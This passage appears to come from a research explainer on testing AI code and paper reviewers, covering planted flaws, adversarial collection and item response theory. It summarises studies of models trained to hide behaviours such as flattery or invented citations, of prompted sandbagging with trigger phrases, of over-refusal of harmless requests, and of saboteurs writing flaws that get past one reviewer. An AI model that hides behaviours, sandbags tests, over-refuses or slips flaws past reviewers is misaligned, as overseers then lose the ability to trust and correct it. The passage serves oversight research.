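The choice of natural bugs explains at least part of this. A bug entered the comparison set only if a person had already noticed it, so the set left out the bugs that people miss. Suppose, for example, that half of all natural bugs are obvious and half are subtle, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the bugs that one reviewer catches, 90% will be obvious. A second, equally good reviewer would then catch 82% of those bugs, but only 50% of all natural bugs. If reviewers caught 60% of the inserted bugs, the inserted bugs would look harder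 than natural ones, even though they were easier on average.

The real bugs in the fuzzing study had been selected in nearly the opposite way. Other people had been fuzzing `file` continuously for years, so most of its easy bugs were probably gone. That study compared planted bugs with the real ones that remained, while the contractors' bugs were compared with real ones that a rater had spotted at the first attempt. Neither study had a fair sample of real bugs, so neither can settle whether planted flaws are generally easier or harder to find than real ones.

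### Keeping only the bugs that a critic misses

The inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study were also hard by design. Contractors could run an AI critic on each bug, and the team asked them to check that the critic missed it in at least one of three tries. This method is called adversarial collection, because the author keeps only the cases that beat some opponent. The team did not enforce the check strictly, and it updated the critic twice during collection. McAleese and colleagues report that the method made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the researchers and for AI critics.

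Requiring the critic to miss a bug at least once in three tries mainly removes bugs that it almost always catches. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent try, the bug qualifies with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time qualifies 88% of the time, and one that it catches nine times in ten still qualifies 27% of the time. Auditors who want a stricter rule could require the critic to miss all three times, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)³. The same two bugs would then qualify 12.5% and 0.1% of the time.

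Whether auditors should collect probes adversarially depends on the claim they are testing. To find out whether the reviewer would stop a capable author, they should let their authors work against the reviewer itself, because the adversary in the company's model can do the same. Adversarial collection is the wrong method for the claim about ordinary mistakes, because it discards flaws that a critic catches and would therefore underestimate how often a similar reviewer catches ordinary mistakes.

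Adversarial collection also makes it hard to compare reviewers fairly. If the auditors filter their probes with one company's model and then test that model against a rival, the first model is at a disadvantage because it has already missed every probe in the set at least once. It would be fairer to filter with a reviewer that is not part of the comparison.

A reviewer can also learn which kinds of flaws people tend to plant. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on those than on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that the version without an extra search step had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If a company's reviewer has trained on flaws like the auditors' probes, its score will probably overstate how well it catches real flaws.

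### Errors planted in scientific papers

The same problems arise for overseers that check scientific papers. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that a checker can catch a randomly flipped sign by testing whether the algebra is consistent, without understanding any physics. Abram recommends errors that agree with the rest of the paper but are physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the conditions in which it holds. In code, the equivalent is a change whose parts all agree with one another but which does the wrong thing. (A set of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, which the section on blind spots discusses, was also too easy in its first version.)

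Authors are well placed to plant such errors in their own work because they know the correct version. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this with five of their own papers. They made three copies of each paper and put six errors in every copy, 90 in total. Some were plain miscalculations, while others took specialist mathematics to notice. Their checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, caught 60% of the errors.

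That figure depends on the mix of errors the team chose. The checker caught 66.7% of the errors in mathematics and formulas but only 53.8% of the wrong cross-references, which a patient person could check without expertise. The difference is weak evidence because there were few errors of each type, but it suggests that authors may be poor judges of what an AI checker will find hard.

Bianchi and colleagues also looked at real errors, but to measure how often the checker was right when it flagged a problem. Human experts examined 316 problems it had flagged in published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. This result doesn't show what share of real errors the checker found, because nobody knew how many the papers contained.

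### Flaws written by AI models

An AI model can easily write thousands of flaws, but if you just ask it for a bug, it may produce an unrealistic one. *Synthetic Students* (2024) asked GPT-4 to write code with the kinds of bug that computing students make. Without further guidance, 68.8% of its bugs were of types outside the distribution of real student bugs. Telling it which types students made cut that share to 6.4%, and telling it how common each type was cut it to 9.6%. Current models may need less help, but giving them a list of real types is still sensible. The list can only cover types that somebody has already noticed.

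Another option is to let an AI agent make its own mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either to introduce a bug deliberately or to add a new feature while keeping everything else working. When the agent accidentally broke an existing test while adding a feature, they kept the result. They compared both kinds of bug with two older collections, one made by undoing changes that human developers had written and the other by automatically altering or rewriting existing code.

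| How the bug arose | Files changed, on average | Claude Sonnet 4 repaired | GPT-4o repaired | GPT-5 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a developer's change | 2.6 | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| Automatic changes to existing code | 1.2 | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Agent told to introduce a bug | 1.3 | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| Agent broke a test while adding a feature | 4.2 | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

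These are repair rates, so they only indirectly indicate how often a reviewer would notice the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did worst on the accidental bugs, but GPT-4o did worst on the deliberate ones, so even the order of difficulty can differ between models.

The accidental bugs also came in much larger changes than the deliberate ones, spread over about four files instead of one, and their types were similar to those in human-written code. Most of the deliberate bugs involved either losing track of a program's state or unintentionally changing shared data. If the auditors want to represent the ordinary mistakes of coding agents, an agent's own accidental bugs are an excellent source. But a test exposed every one of them, so a reviewer that can run the same tests would catch them all without reading the code. The auditors should therefore use tests that the reviewer cannot see.

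*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method between inventing bugs and replaying real ones. Its system learns from past bug fixes and applies similar changes in reverse to break working code. People judged the resulting bugs more realistic than those from a model simply told to edit the code, and AI models also solved fewer of them.

### Models trained to misbehave

Some overseers audit a whole AI model for bad tendencies that its makers don't know about. A test case for this kind of overseer is a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

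For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 example conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4 that researchers had caught behaving this way. They then gave every model a standing instruction saying that it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour.

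Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The team therefore used two kinds of training to teach them to conceal the behaviour. In the weaker version, the models learned from conversations with the confessions edited out. In the stronger version, they also saw the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

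An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. This scoring is lenient, since a real auditor who made nine false accusations along with a true one would not be very useful. The team ran the investigation 16 times for each model in each of 13 set-ups.

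Averaged over the set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the way the team planted and hid a behaviour changed how hard it was to find, even though an auditor would describe the problem the same way in either case.

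The most successful tool, for example, has the model continue many pieces of plain text instead of answering questions as an assistant. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, probably because a model that has learned from documents tends to reproduce parts of them. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tried the text tool only on the easiest group would have concluded that it nearly solved the problem. In that group the agent was partly finding traces of the planting, much as AFL found constants that LAVA had left in the program.

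The team refined its tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment training, so the tools may have suited those models better, which could explain part of the gap. Nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, produces models similar to one that has picked up a bad tendency by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops more diffusely. If so, even their hardest models could be too easy as test cases.

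Testers also need to check that the model really misbehaves. If it hardly ever does, an overseer may find nothing wrong because the test case is flawed. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. They selected these models by measuring how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the untrained version.

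Kane and colleagues also tried their auditing method on behaviours that nobody had planted. They retrain a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up sooner. One model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes pretends to have run code. Their own test prompts did not bring this out, but another group had discovered it with a very large search. When Kane and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that full retraining produced for pretended code runs. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found. Though few, these natural cases are a useful check on whether a method that finds planted behaviours detects more than the planting.

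### Comparing probes with natural failures

The auditors of the code reviewer can make the same check more systematically. They first need natural failures that were found late or by some means other than review, such as bugs that caused incidents in live use, surfaced months after release, or made an automated test fail. They should leave out bugs that a reviewer caught at the time, or report them separately, because the study by Yang and colleagues showed that AI reviewers do better on bugs that human reviewers also caught. Even this collection lacks the failures that nobody has found, so it is probably still a little too easy.

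*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of computer-chip designs, is a good model for the comparison. Its natural bugs were mostly mistakes by AI code generators, and were found by a simulator rather than a reviewer. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had one version with a natural bug and another with a planted bug, made by changing a single operator in the correct version. Twelve AI reviewers judged both versions of each design. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 judgements and the planted bug in nine of 504.

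Both kinds of bug occurred in the same designs, so differences in difficulty between designs cannot explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that a single changed symbol is easy to see, whereas an AI-written bug is surrounded by code that a model generated to look right. The 504 judgements cover only 42 designs, so they are weaker evidence than 504 independent judgements would be, but ten of the twelve reviewers showed the same pattern.

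**Every planted flaw should be confirmed as a real one.** In an earlier set of 120 designs, Mahmud found six supposed bugs whose logic was sound and which had failed only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. These six made up half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed. Three of them had also made most reviewers seem to have a blind spot, missing 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator. This pattern disappeared when Mahmud removed them. Planted flaws need the same check, especially if an AI model wrote them. Abram warns that a supposed error may be only an acceptable variation. An engineer who did not write the flaw should be able to show what problem it causes.

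For each natural failure, the auditors can write a probe of the same type, in a change of similar size and in an equally obscure part of the code. A one-line flaw in a central file is a bad match for a natural bug that spans four files and involves a rarely used feature. The planted flaw should also be about as serious as the natural one, and the next section describes how to grade seriousness.

Suppose the auditors collect 30 bugs that were discovered late and write 30 probes to match them. They can then give all 60 to several reviewers, including a fairly weak one, because results from a reviewer that catches everything can't show whether one set is easier. If the weak reviewer catches 27 of the probes and 18 of the natural bugs, the probes are probably too easy. The auditors should rewrite them, or at least not present 90% as the reviewer's detection rate for ordinary mistakes.

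**A classifier can test whether planted flaws look different from natural ones.** The auditors can show an AI model labeled examples of both, then ask it to sort cases it has not seen. If half of 120 new cases are planted, a guesser would score between roughly 41% and 59% in 95% of trials, so a score of 57% is not strong evidence of a difference. If the classifier does much better, the auditors should find out what it relies on, such as unusual variable names or the length of the change, and rewrite the planted flaws accordingly.

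McAleese and colleagues ran a related check, but they trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better. Success on that task is hard to interpret, because a classifier could succeed by finding the bug, as a good reviewer should. Comparing planted flaws with natural ones avoids this problem because every sample contains a bug. The improvement with size is also a reason to use a classifier at least as capable as the overseer, since a stronger model might tell planted flaws from natural ones even if a weaker one cannot.

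Two flaws can look alike and still differ in how hard they are to detect, so auditors still need to compare detection rates even when a classifier can't tell the flaws apart. A matched set is also little help with deliberate sabotage, because few companies have a collection of confirmed cases to match. The classifier is still useful there, since a saboteur would probably want a flaw to pass for an honest mistake, but the auditors should not make sabotage probes easier just to match natural bugs. They could write 30 of their 60 changes to match late-found bugs and develop the other 30 by trying to get flaws past the reviewer. They would then report the two detection rates separately, because an average would not show how well the reviewer catches either ordinary mistakes or flaws planted by a capable author.

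## Measuring how hard each probe is

Suppose the reviewer flags all 60 of the auditors' flawed changes. To interpret that score, the auditors need to know how good a reviewer has to be to catch each flaw. They can ask the person who wrote the flaw how hard it is to catch, time engineers as they look for it, or give it to a panel of other reviewers and count how many catch it. They can also fit a statistical model to the panel's results, which takes more work but puts the difficulty of the flaws and the skill of the reviewers on the same scale.

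### The author's opinion

Test writers often label their items easy, medium or hard. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, labeled this way according to how many steps of reasoning each one needed. Only three of the twelve models that answered them did steadily worse from easy to medium to hard.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared human measures of difficulty, including expert ratings, school grade and the number of reasoning steps, with the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. Most of the human measures had little or no correlation with how difficult a question was for the models. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. The results came from a public leaderboard,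 where many models were much weaker than the reviewers a company would use today, so the human measures may correlate better with difficulty for current models.

AI authors may be no better at judging difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of economics exam tasks without solving them, and their ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185). The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings hardly tracked their accuracy.

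### Planted errors at three severities

Labels worked somewhat better in a study of AI systems that review scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had AI models plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The AI reviewers saw four versions of each paper, three with up to four planted errors each and one with none.

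Twelve AI reviewers took part, although one read only the astrophysics papers. The strongest were the team's own system, Skepthical, and two others working from the same long instructions (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code). These three caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. The weakest were two small models specially trained for reviewing. They caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors, so blatant errors alone would have been enough to show that they were weak.

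AI judges decided whether a review had identified each error. A human checked 132 of these decisions for one paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had counted an error as identified when it wasn't, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

For almost every reviewer, the average detection rate rose from subtle to blatant errors. Among the general errors, however, the difficulty labels were partly in the wrong order. With the two weakest systems excluded, reviewers of the machine-learning papers caught 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are trivial but easy to spot, while a clear error might be a result that contradicted the paper's description of its method.

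Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that errors with the same difficulty label may not be equally hard to catch if they are of different types. In the astrophysics papers, the reviewers caught 54% of the subtle numerical errors but only 24% of the blatant citation errors. If an auditor reported results on "blatant errors" without giving the mix of types, the same reviewer could look good or bad depending on that mix.

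The team measured false alarms in this study as the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that were clearly wrong, not as the share of clean papers that the reviewer flagged. This figure was below 10% for most reviewers. Skepthical, for example, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and 2.8% were clearly wrong. The judges confirmed the others as real problems or found them ambiguous.

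On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61.3% of the errors with the long instructions and 68.9% with a much shorter version. But the shorter version also raised clearly wrong flags from 3.4% to 17.1%.

**Seriousness needs its own grade.** The severity scale in this study mostly combines how large an error is with how visible it is, and in code these can differ widely. One wrong character in an access check may be almost invisible and let anyone read customers' data, while a misspelt error message is obvious and harmless. The auditors could grade each flaw by what would happen if the change went live, using a short written scale, such as "cosmetic", "breaks a feature" and "exposes data or gives an outsider control". Two engineers should grade the flaws separately, without knowing which ones the reviewer caught, because a flaw that everybody missed may seem more serious in hindsight.

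### How long people take

The auditors could measure how hard each flaw is to find by timing engineers as they search for it. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take people, and AISI does the same for cybersecurity tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI as well, but there was almost no such trend among tasks that took people between two and thirty minutes. If finding flaws followed the same pattern, a flaw that took an engineer 25 minutes to find might be no harder for an AI reviewer than one that took three.

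Human and AI difficulty can also differ much more than this. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that were slow for people were hard for AI agents, but so were 44.4% of the quick ones. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, shows the opposite mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong.

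Times are also hard to collect. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. This would be a bigger problem with planted flaws, because the auditors are most interested in flaws that engineers rarely find. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty from AI results and converts it into human time, so researchers needn't time people on every new benchmark. The auditors could similarly time engineers on a few flaws and estimate the rest. Human results are the right measure if the overseer is a person, but for an AI reviewer it makes more sense to see which flaws other AI reviewers catch.

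### How many of a panel catch it

If 19 of 20 reviewers on a panel catch a flaw, it is easy for that panel, and if only three catch it, it is hard. This pass rate is a simple measure of difficulty and usually a better one than the author's opinion. But pass rates from different panels are not comparable. A flaw that 60% of last year's reviewers caught might be easier or harder than one that 60% of this year's reviewers catch, depending on how much the reviewers have improved.

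A very low pass rate is also hard to interpret, because the probe may be faulty. *MMGist* (2026) gave 12 models 23,250 questions about images. On 695 of them, no model's answer was marked correct, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those questions were defective. Some had a wrong official answer, some were ambiguous, and some had a scoring rule that rejected correct answers.

### The two-parameter model

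Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. For an oversight test, the reviewers are the students and the planted flaws are the questions. The common two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given reviewer catches a given flaw. The Greek letter θ (theta) is the reviewer's ability, and b is the flaw's difficulty on the same scale. The flaw's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of detection rises as ability passes b. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When a reviewer's ability equals a flaw's difficulty, θ − b is zero and P is one half.

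If a flaw has b = 1 and a = 1, a reviewer of ability 0 catches it 27% of the time, one of ability 1 catches it 50% of the time, and one of ability 2 catches it 73% of the time. With a = 2 and the same difficulty, those figures would be 12%, 50% and 88%, so the flaw would separate the reviewers more clearly.

Nobody can observe a, b or θ directly, so a computer program estimates them by finding the values that best fit the table of which reviewers caught which flaws. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts often set the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

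If every reviewer has tried every flaw and all the flaws have the same discrimination, the model ranks the flaws in the same order as their pass rates. The model is more useful when reviewers have tried different flaws, because it can adjust for some reviewers having faced a harder set. Auditors can also use it to calculate how much they learn from a probe of a given difficulty.

### Why 60 easy probes are worth about 11

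The information that a probe carries about a reviewer's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a and P have the same meaning as before. It is largest when P is one half. The reason is easiest to see by comparing two reviewers whose abilities differ by one unit. On 60 flaws at the weaker one's level, with a = 1, they would catch an average of 30 and 44. On 60 flaws that were three units easier, they would catch about 57 and 59, and one lucky result could hide the difference.

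This table gives the figures for probes with a = 1.

| Units by which the probe is too easy (θ − b) | Chance of detection | Information | Probes needed to equal ten matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (matched) | 50% | 0.250 | 10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 13 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 24 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | about 55 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | about 142 |

Information from separate probes adds up. Sixty probes that are three units too easy provide a total of 60 × 0.045, or about 2.7. A matched probe provides 0.25, so about 11 matched probes would provide as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, which is about 0.6 units for the 60 easy probes and 0.26 for 60 matched ones.

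Probes that are too hard carry equally little information on average, because the reviewer misses almost all of them. Higher discrimination makes a probe more informative only if its difficulty is near the reviewer's level. Doubling the discrimination a from 1 to 2 raises the information in a matched probe from 0.25 to 1, but reduces it from 0.045 to 0.01 for a probe three units too easy, because the reviewer is then almost certain to catch it.

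If the reviewer catches all 60 probes, a higher estimate of the reviewer's ability always fits the result slightly better than a lower one. The program can return a finite estimate only if the analyst adds an assumption, such as that extreme abilities are rare. The auditors therefore need some probes that the reviewer misses.

### Building the scale

The auditors first assemble a panel of reviewers of varied ability, including some weak ones. They can easily get this variety by using older models or different instructions. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence prompt and 61.0% with the long instructions.

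Variants of one model probably share many weaknesses, however, so a panel can be less varied than its size suggests. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of a well-known set of exam questions, covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. To limit this overlap, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation below 0.8 for every pair.

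Next, every reviewer examines every probe, mixed with sound changes, and a probe counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies the planted flaw. Repeated runs of one reviewer are useful but don't replace additional reviewers. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI model either succeeded in all its runs at a task or failed in all of them. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent.

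The auditors then fit the model. With 20 reviewers, they should probably use the simpler one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, which gives every probe the same discrimination. Even in the best case, each difficulty estimate would have a standard error of about 0.45 units, so estimated differences between individual probes would be rough.

Two-parameter fits need many more reviewers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split a large cohort of models in half, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half also discriminated well in the other. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. This rose to 68% when the team added assumptions that ruled out extreme values.

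**A probe that strong reviewers miss may be defective.** If a planted "flaw" is actually harmless, good reviewers will rightly let it through and poor ones may flag it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) checks for defective items by comparing each item with the rest of the test. An item is suspect if the models that pass it did no better on the other items than the models that fail it. The answer key may be wrong, or the item may test something unintended, such as a quirk of formatting, which *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also counts as a defect.

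Land and Bikel use a more elaborate version of the same idea. They fit each item twice, once assuming that very able models will agree with the official answer and once assuming that they won't, and see which assumption fits better. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to a strong AI model that weighed the judgements of several other models. Some of these errors came from planting flaws in answers. One benchmark treated a terse answer as correct and paired it with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw, but the terseness could be the worse fault.

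Auditors shouldn't automatically delete suspect probes from an oversight test, though, because a probe written to exploit a weakness of the strongest reviewers would produce the same pattern as a defective one. An engineer should examine each suspect probe first, and the auditors should delete it only if its flaw turns out not to be real. The same applies to probes that nobody catches. The program can't place them on the scale, and benchmark studies often discard them, but they may be the most important results for the auditors.

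### Anchors and saturation

Suppose the auditors write a second set of probes next year and fit it with a stronger panel. If the panel's average ability is again 0, the new difficulties will not be comparable with the old ones, because the same zero now stands for better reviewers. To link the sets, the auditors can include some old probes, called anchor items, in the new test. If the anchors had an average difficulty of 0.2 in the first fit and −0.9 in the second, the auditors add 1.1 to every new difficulty and ability. (With the two-parameter model they may also need to stretch or shrink the scale.)

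This works only if the anchors have not become easier. If a developer has trained its reviewer on them, the adjustment will be too large, and the new probes will seem harder and the reviewers more able than they are. The auditors should keep the anchors secret and check whether the difficulty of some has shifted relative to the others. They can't detect a leak this way if it made all the anchors easier by the same amount.

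*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) runs such a check by comparing the difficulty of the same questions in several languages. It uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least as anchors, then tests whether each of the other questions shifted in difficulty by more than chance would explain. Testers call such a shift differential item functioning. The auditors could use the same test to find flaws that are unusually hard to detect for one company's models, or for AI reviewers compared with people.

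A set of probes is saturated when reviewers catch nearly all of them. In MMGist's tests, 49.7% of the questions had an average accuracy above 90%. IRT can recover some differences near the top of a scale if there are enough items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted IRT models to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That benchmark had 1,000 items, so a score of 95.7% meant 43 failures and a score of 99.9% meant one. With 60 probes, the same rates would produce about three failures and none, which is much weaker evidence of a difference.

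Eventually the auditors will need harder probes. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, has many items that are clearly beyond current models, provided that the items are sound. The strongest model tested has an estimated ability of about 1.63, while item difficulties go up to 14.9, though estimates so far above every model's ability are partly extrapolation. The auditors should give new hard probes to the panel along with the anchors, so that the new probes are on the existing scale.

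### Choosing probes one at a time

Once the auditors know how difficult each probe is, they don't have to give every reviewer the whole set. In adaptive testing, a program starts with a guess at the reviewer's ability and picks the probe that gives the most information at that level. After the reviewer examines it, the program updates the estimate and chooses again from the remaining probes. The probes soon get harder for a reviewer that keeps catching flaws and easier for one that keeps missing them.

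Adaptive testing can require far fewer items than a full benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues tried to reproduce each full benchmark's ranking of models with a rank correlation above 0.90. Where that was possible, adaptive testing cut the number of items by at least 80%, and by 99.9% on the study's largest English-language set of harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on three benchmarks from about ten adaptively chosen items, with 18–34% less error than from ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests grew longer. With 50 items, random selection recovered scores at least as well on five of their eight benchmarks.

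Adaptive testing would be a good way for the company to check quickly whether an update had made its reviewer worse. It is less suitable as the main evidence that the reviewer can stop a saboteur. Ten probes may be enough to estimate a reviewer's general ability but still miss an entire class of flaws that it can't detect. Unlike an adaptive adversary, an adaptive test chooses from existing probes and never writes a new one in response to a failure. The most informative probes are also more likely to leak because they are used repeatedly.

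Spagliardi and colleagues tried one method of choosing a fixed set of test items that divides the items into four groups by difficulty and takes informative ones from each group in turn. This would suit auditors who want to give every reviewer the same probes but don't want most of them to be easy.

### Reporting results by difficulty

Even a carefully measured set of probes has an average that depends on its mix. Suppose the auditors use 20 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard probes, and the reviewer catches 19, 14 and 8. Its overall detection rate is 68%. If ordinary mistakes at the company are 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the same performance corresponds to a rate of 82%:

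0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 82%

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) recommends reporting a curve of performance against difficulty instead of a single average. It shows that the curve can be used to convert results from a deliberately hard test into expected results on the original mix of items. This requires the hard items in the test to be a fair sample of the hard items in the original mix. The auditors can therefore convert results for probes that match the company's natural failures, but not for flaws that someone wrote to beat the reviewer, because those may have the same measured difficulty for quite different reasons.

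### More than one skill

Zubeldia and colleagues found clear exceptions to the assumption behind a single ability score, that a better reviewer is better at catching every kind of flaw. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors and Claude Code with the long instructions caught 26.7%, but Claude Code caught more of the numerical errors, 91.1% against 80.0%. Within each type, the errors one system caught had almost no correlation with those the other caught. Skepthical has to fetch and read the cited papers, whereas Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. The two systems would look fairly similar on one general scale.

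Safety benchmarks for language models show the same problem on a larger scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and truthfulness. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors, but all of them ruled out a single factor.

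Refusal strictness matters especially for overseers. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless ones, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. Much of their apparent skill at recognising harmful requests was thus a general tendency to refuse. Reports should therefore always give a reviewer's false-positive rate beside its estimated ability.

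The auditors could fit a separate scale for each important class of flaw, such as access control, data handling and changes that span several files. With three classes, sixty probes would give only 20 per class. If the auditors can't run more, they should at least list the results by class and not rely on the fitted ability alone.

### Detecting a model that changes its behaviour in tests

An IRT model also predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass, so results that don't fit the prediction can be a warning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging. They made models seem safer than they normally were by telling them that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the models were cautious about every request, and in others only about the category of harm they handled worst, or only when a request contained a trigger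 phrase.

The team first measured person-fit, which is how well a model's pattern of passes and failures agrees with its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones fits badly, even if its total score is ordinary. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of honest models. The check caught 90% of runs where the model was cautious about one category and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of runs where the model was cautious throughout. A model that changes all its answers in the same direction can look like an ordinary model with a different ability.

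If the tester has an earlier ability estimate for the same model, a large change from it can reveal this more general shift. A 40-item test caught 84% of the runs where the model was cautious throughout, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. However, a second check also gives an honest model a second chance to be wrongly flagged.

These are good results against simple sandbagging, but there were only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were sandbagging because a prompt told them to. The team did not test models trained to evade the checks, and expects that a scheming model might be harder to catch because it could vary its answers more carefully. Normal person-fit is therefore weak evidence that a capable overseer or test taker is behaving honestly. The method is more useful to the auditors for flagging results that should be investigated, such as when a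 reviewer catches several very hard flaws but misses a glaring one.

### Beyond the panel's range

Difficulty estimates can be very stable for ordinary test questions. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimates from two random groups of 500 models had a correlation of 0.992. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that estimates also stayed fairly stable when the analysis left out all models from one developer. Kordi and colleagues found that a newer family of models, not used in their estimates, also did worse as estimated difficulty rose.

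A panel's ratings can mislead when a flaw is aimed at one particular reviewer. A saboteur might find a change that 19 of 20 panel members would catch but that the company's reviewer nearly always misses. The panel would rate that flaw as easy, which would be correct for most reviewers but badly wrong for the company's. For such flaws, the number of attempts the author needed is a better measure of difficulty.

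Estimates are also poor for a reviewer that is far better or worse than every member of the panel, since few probes will be near its level. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by generating new items near the limit of such a model's ability and placing them on the existing scale. This extends the measured range, but only as far as the system can write harder items that are still sound.

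The auditors have no evidence about difficulties above that of the hardest measured probe. If no panel member catches a flaw, its difficulty might be slightly or enormously above the best reviewer's ability. Extending a trend upwards is also unsafe. Nguyen and Fithian note that, when difficulty is measured by human working time, there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the pattern of current ones.

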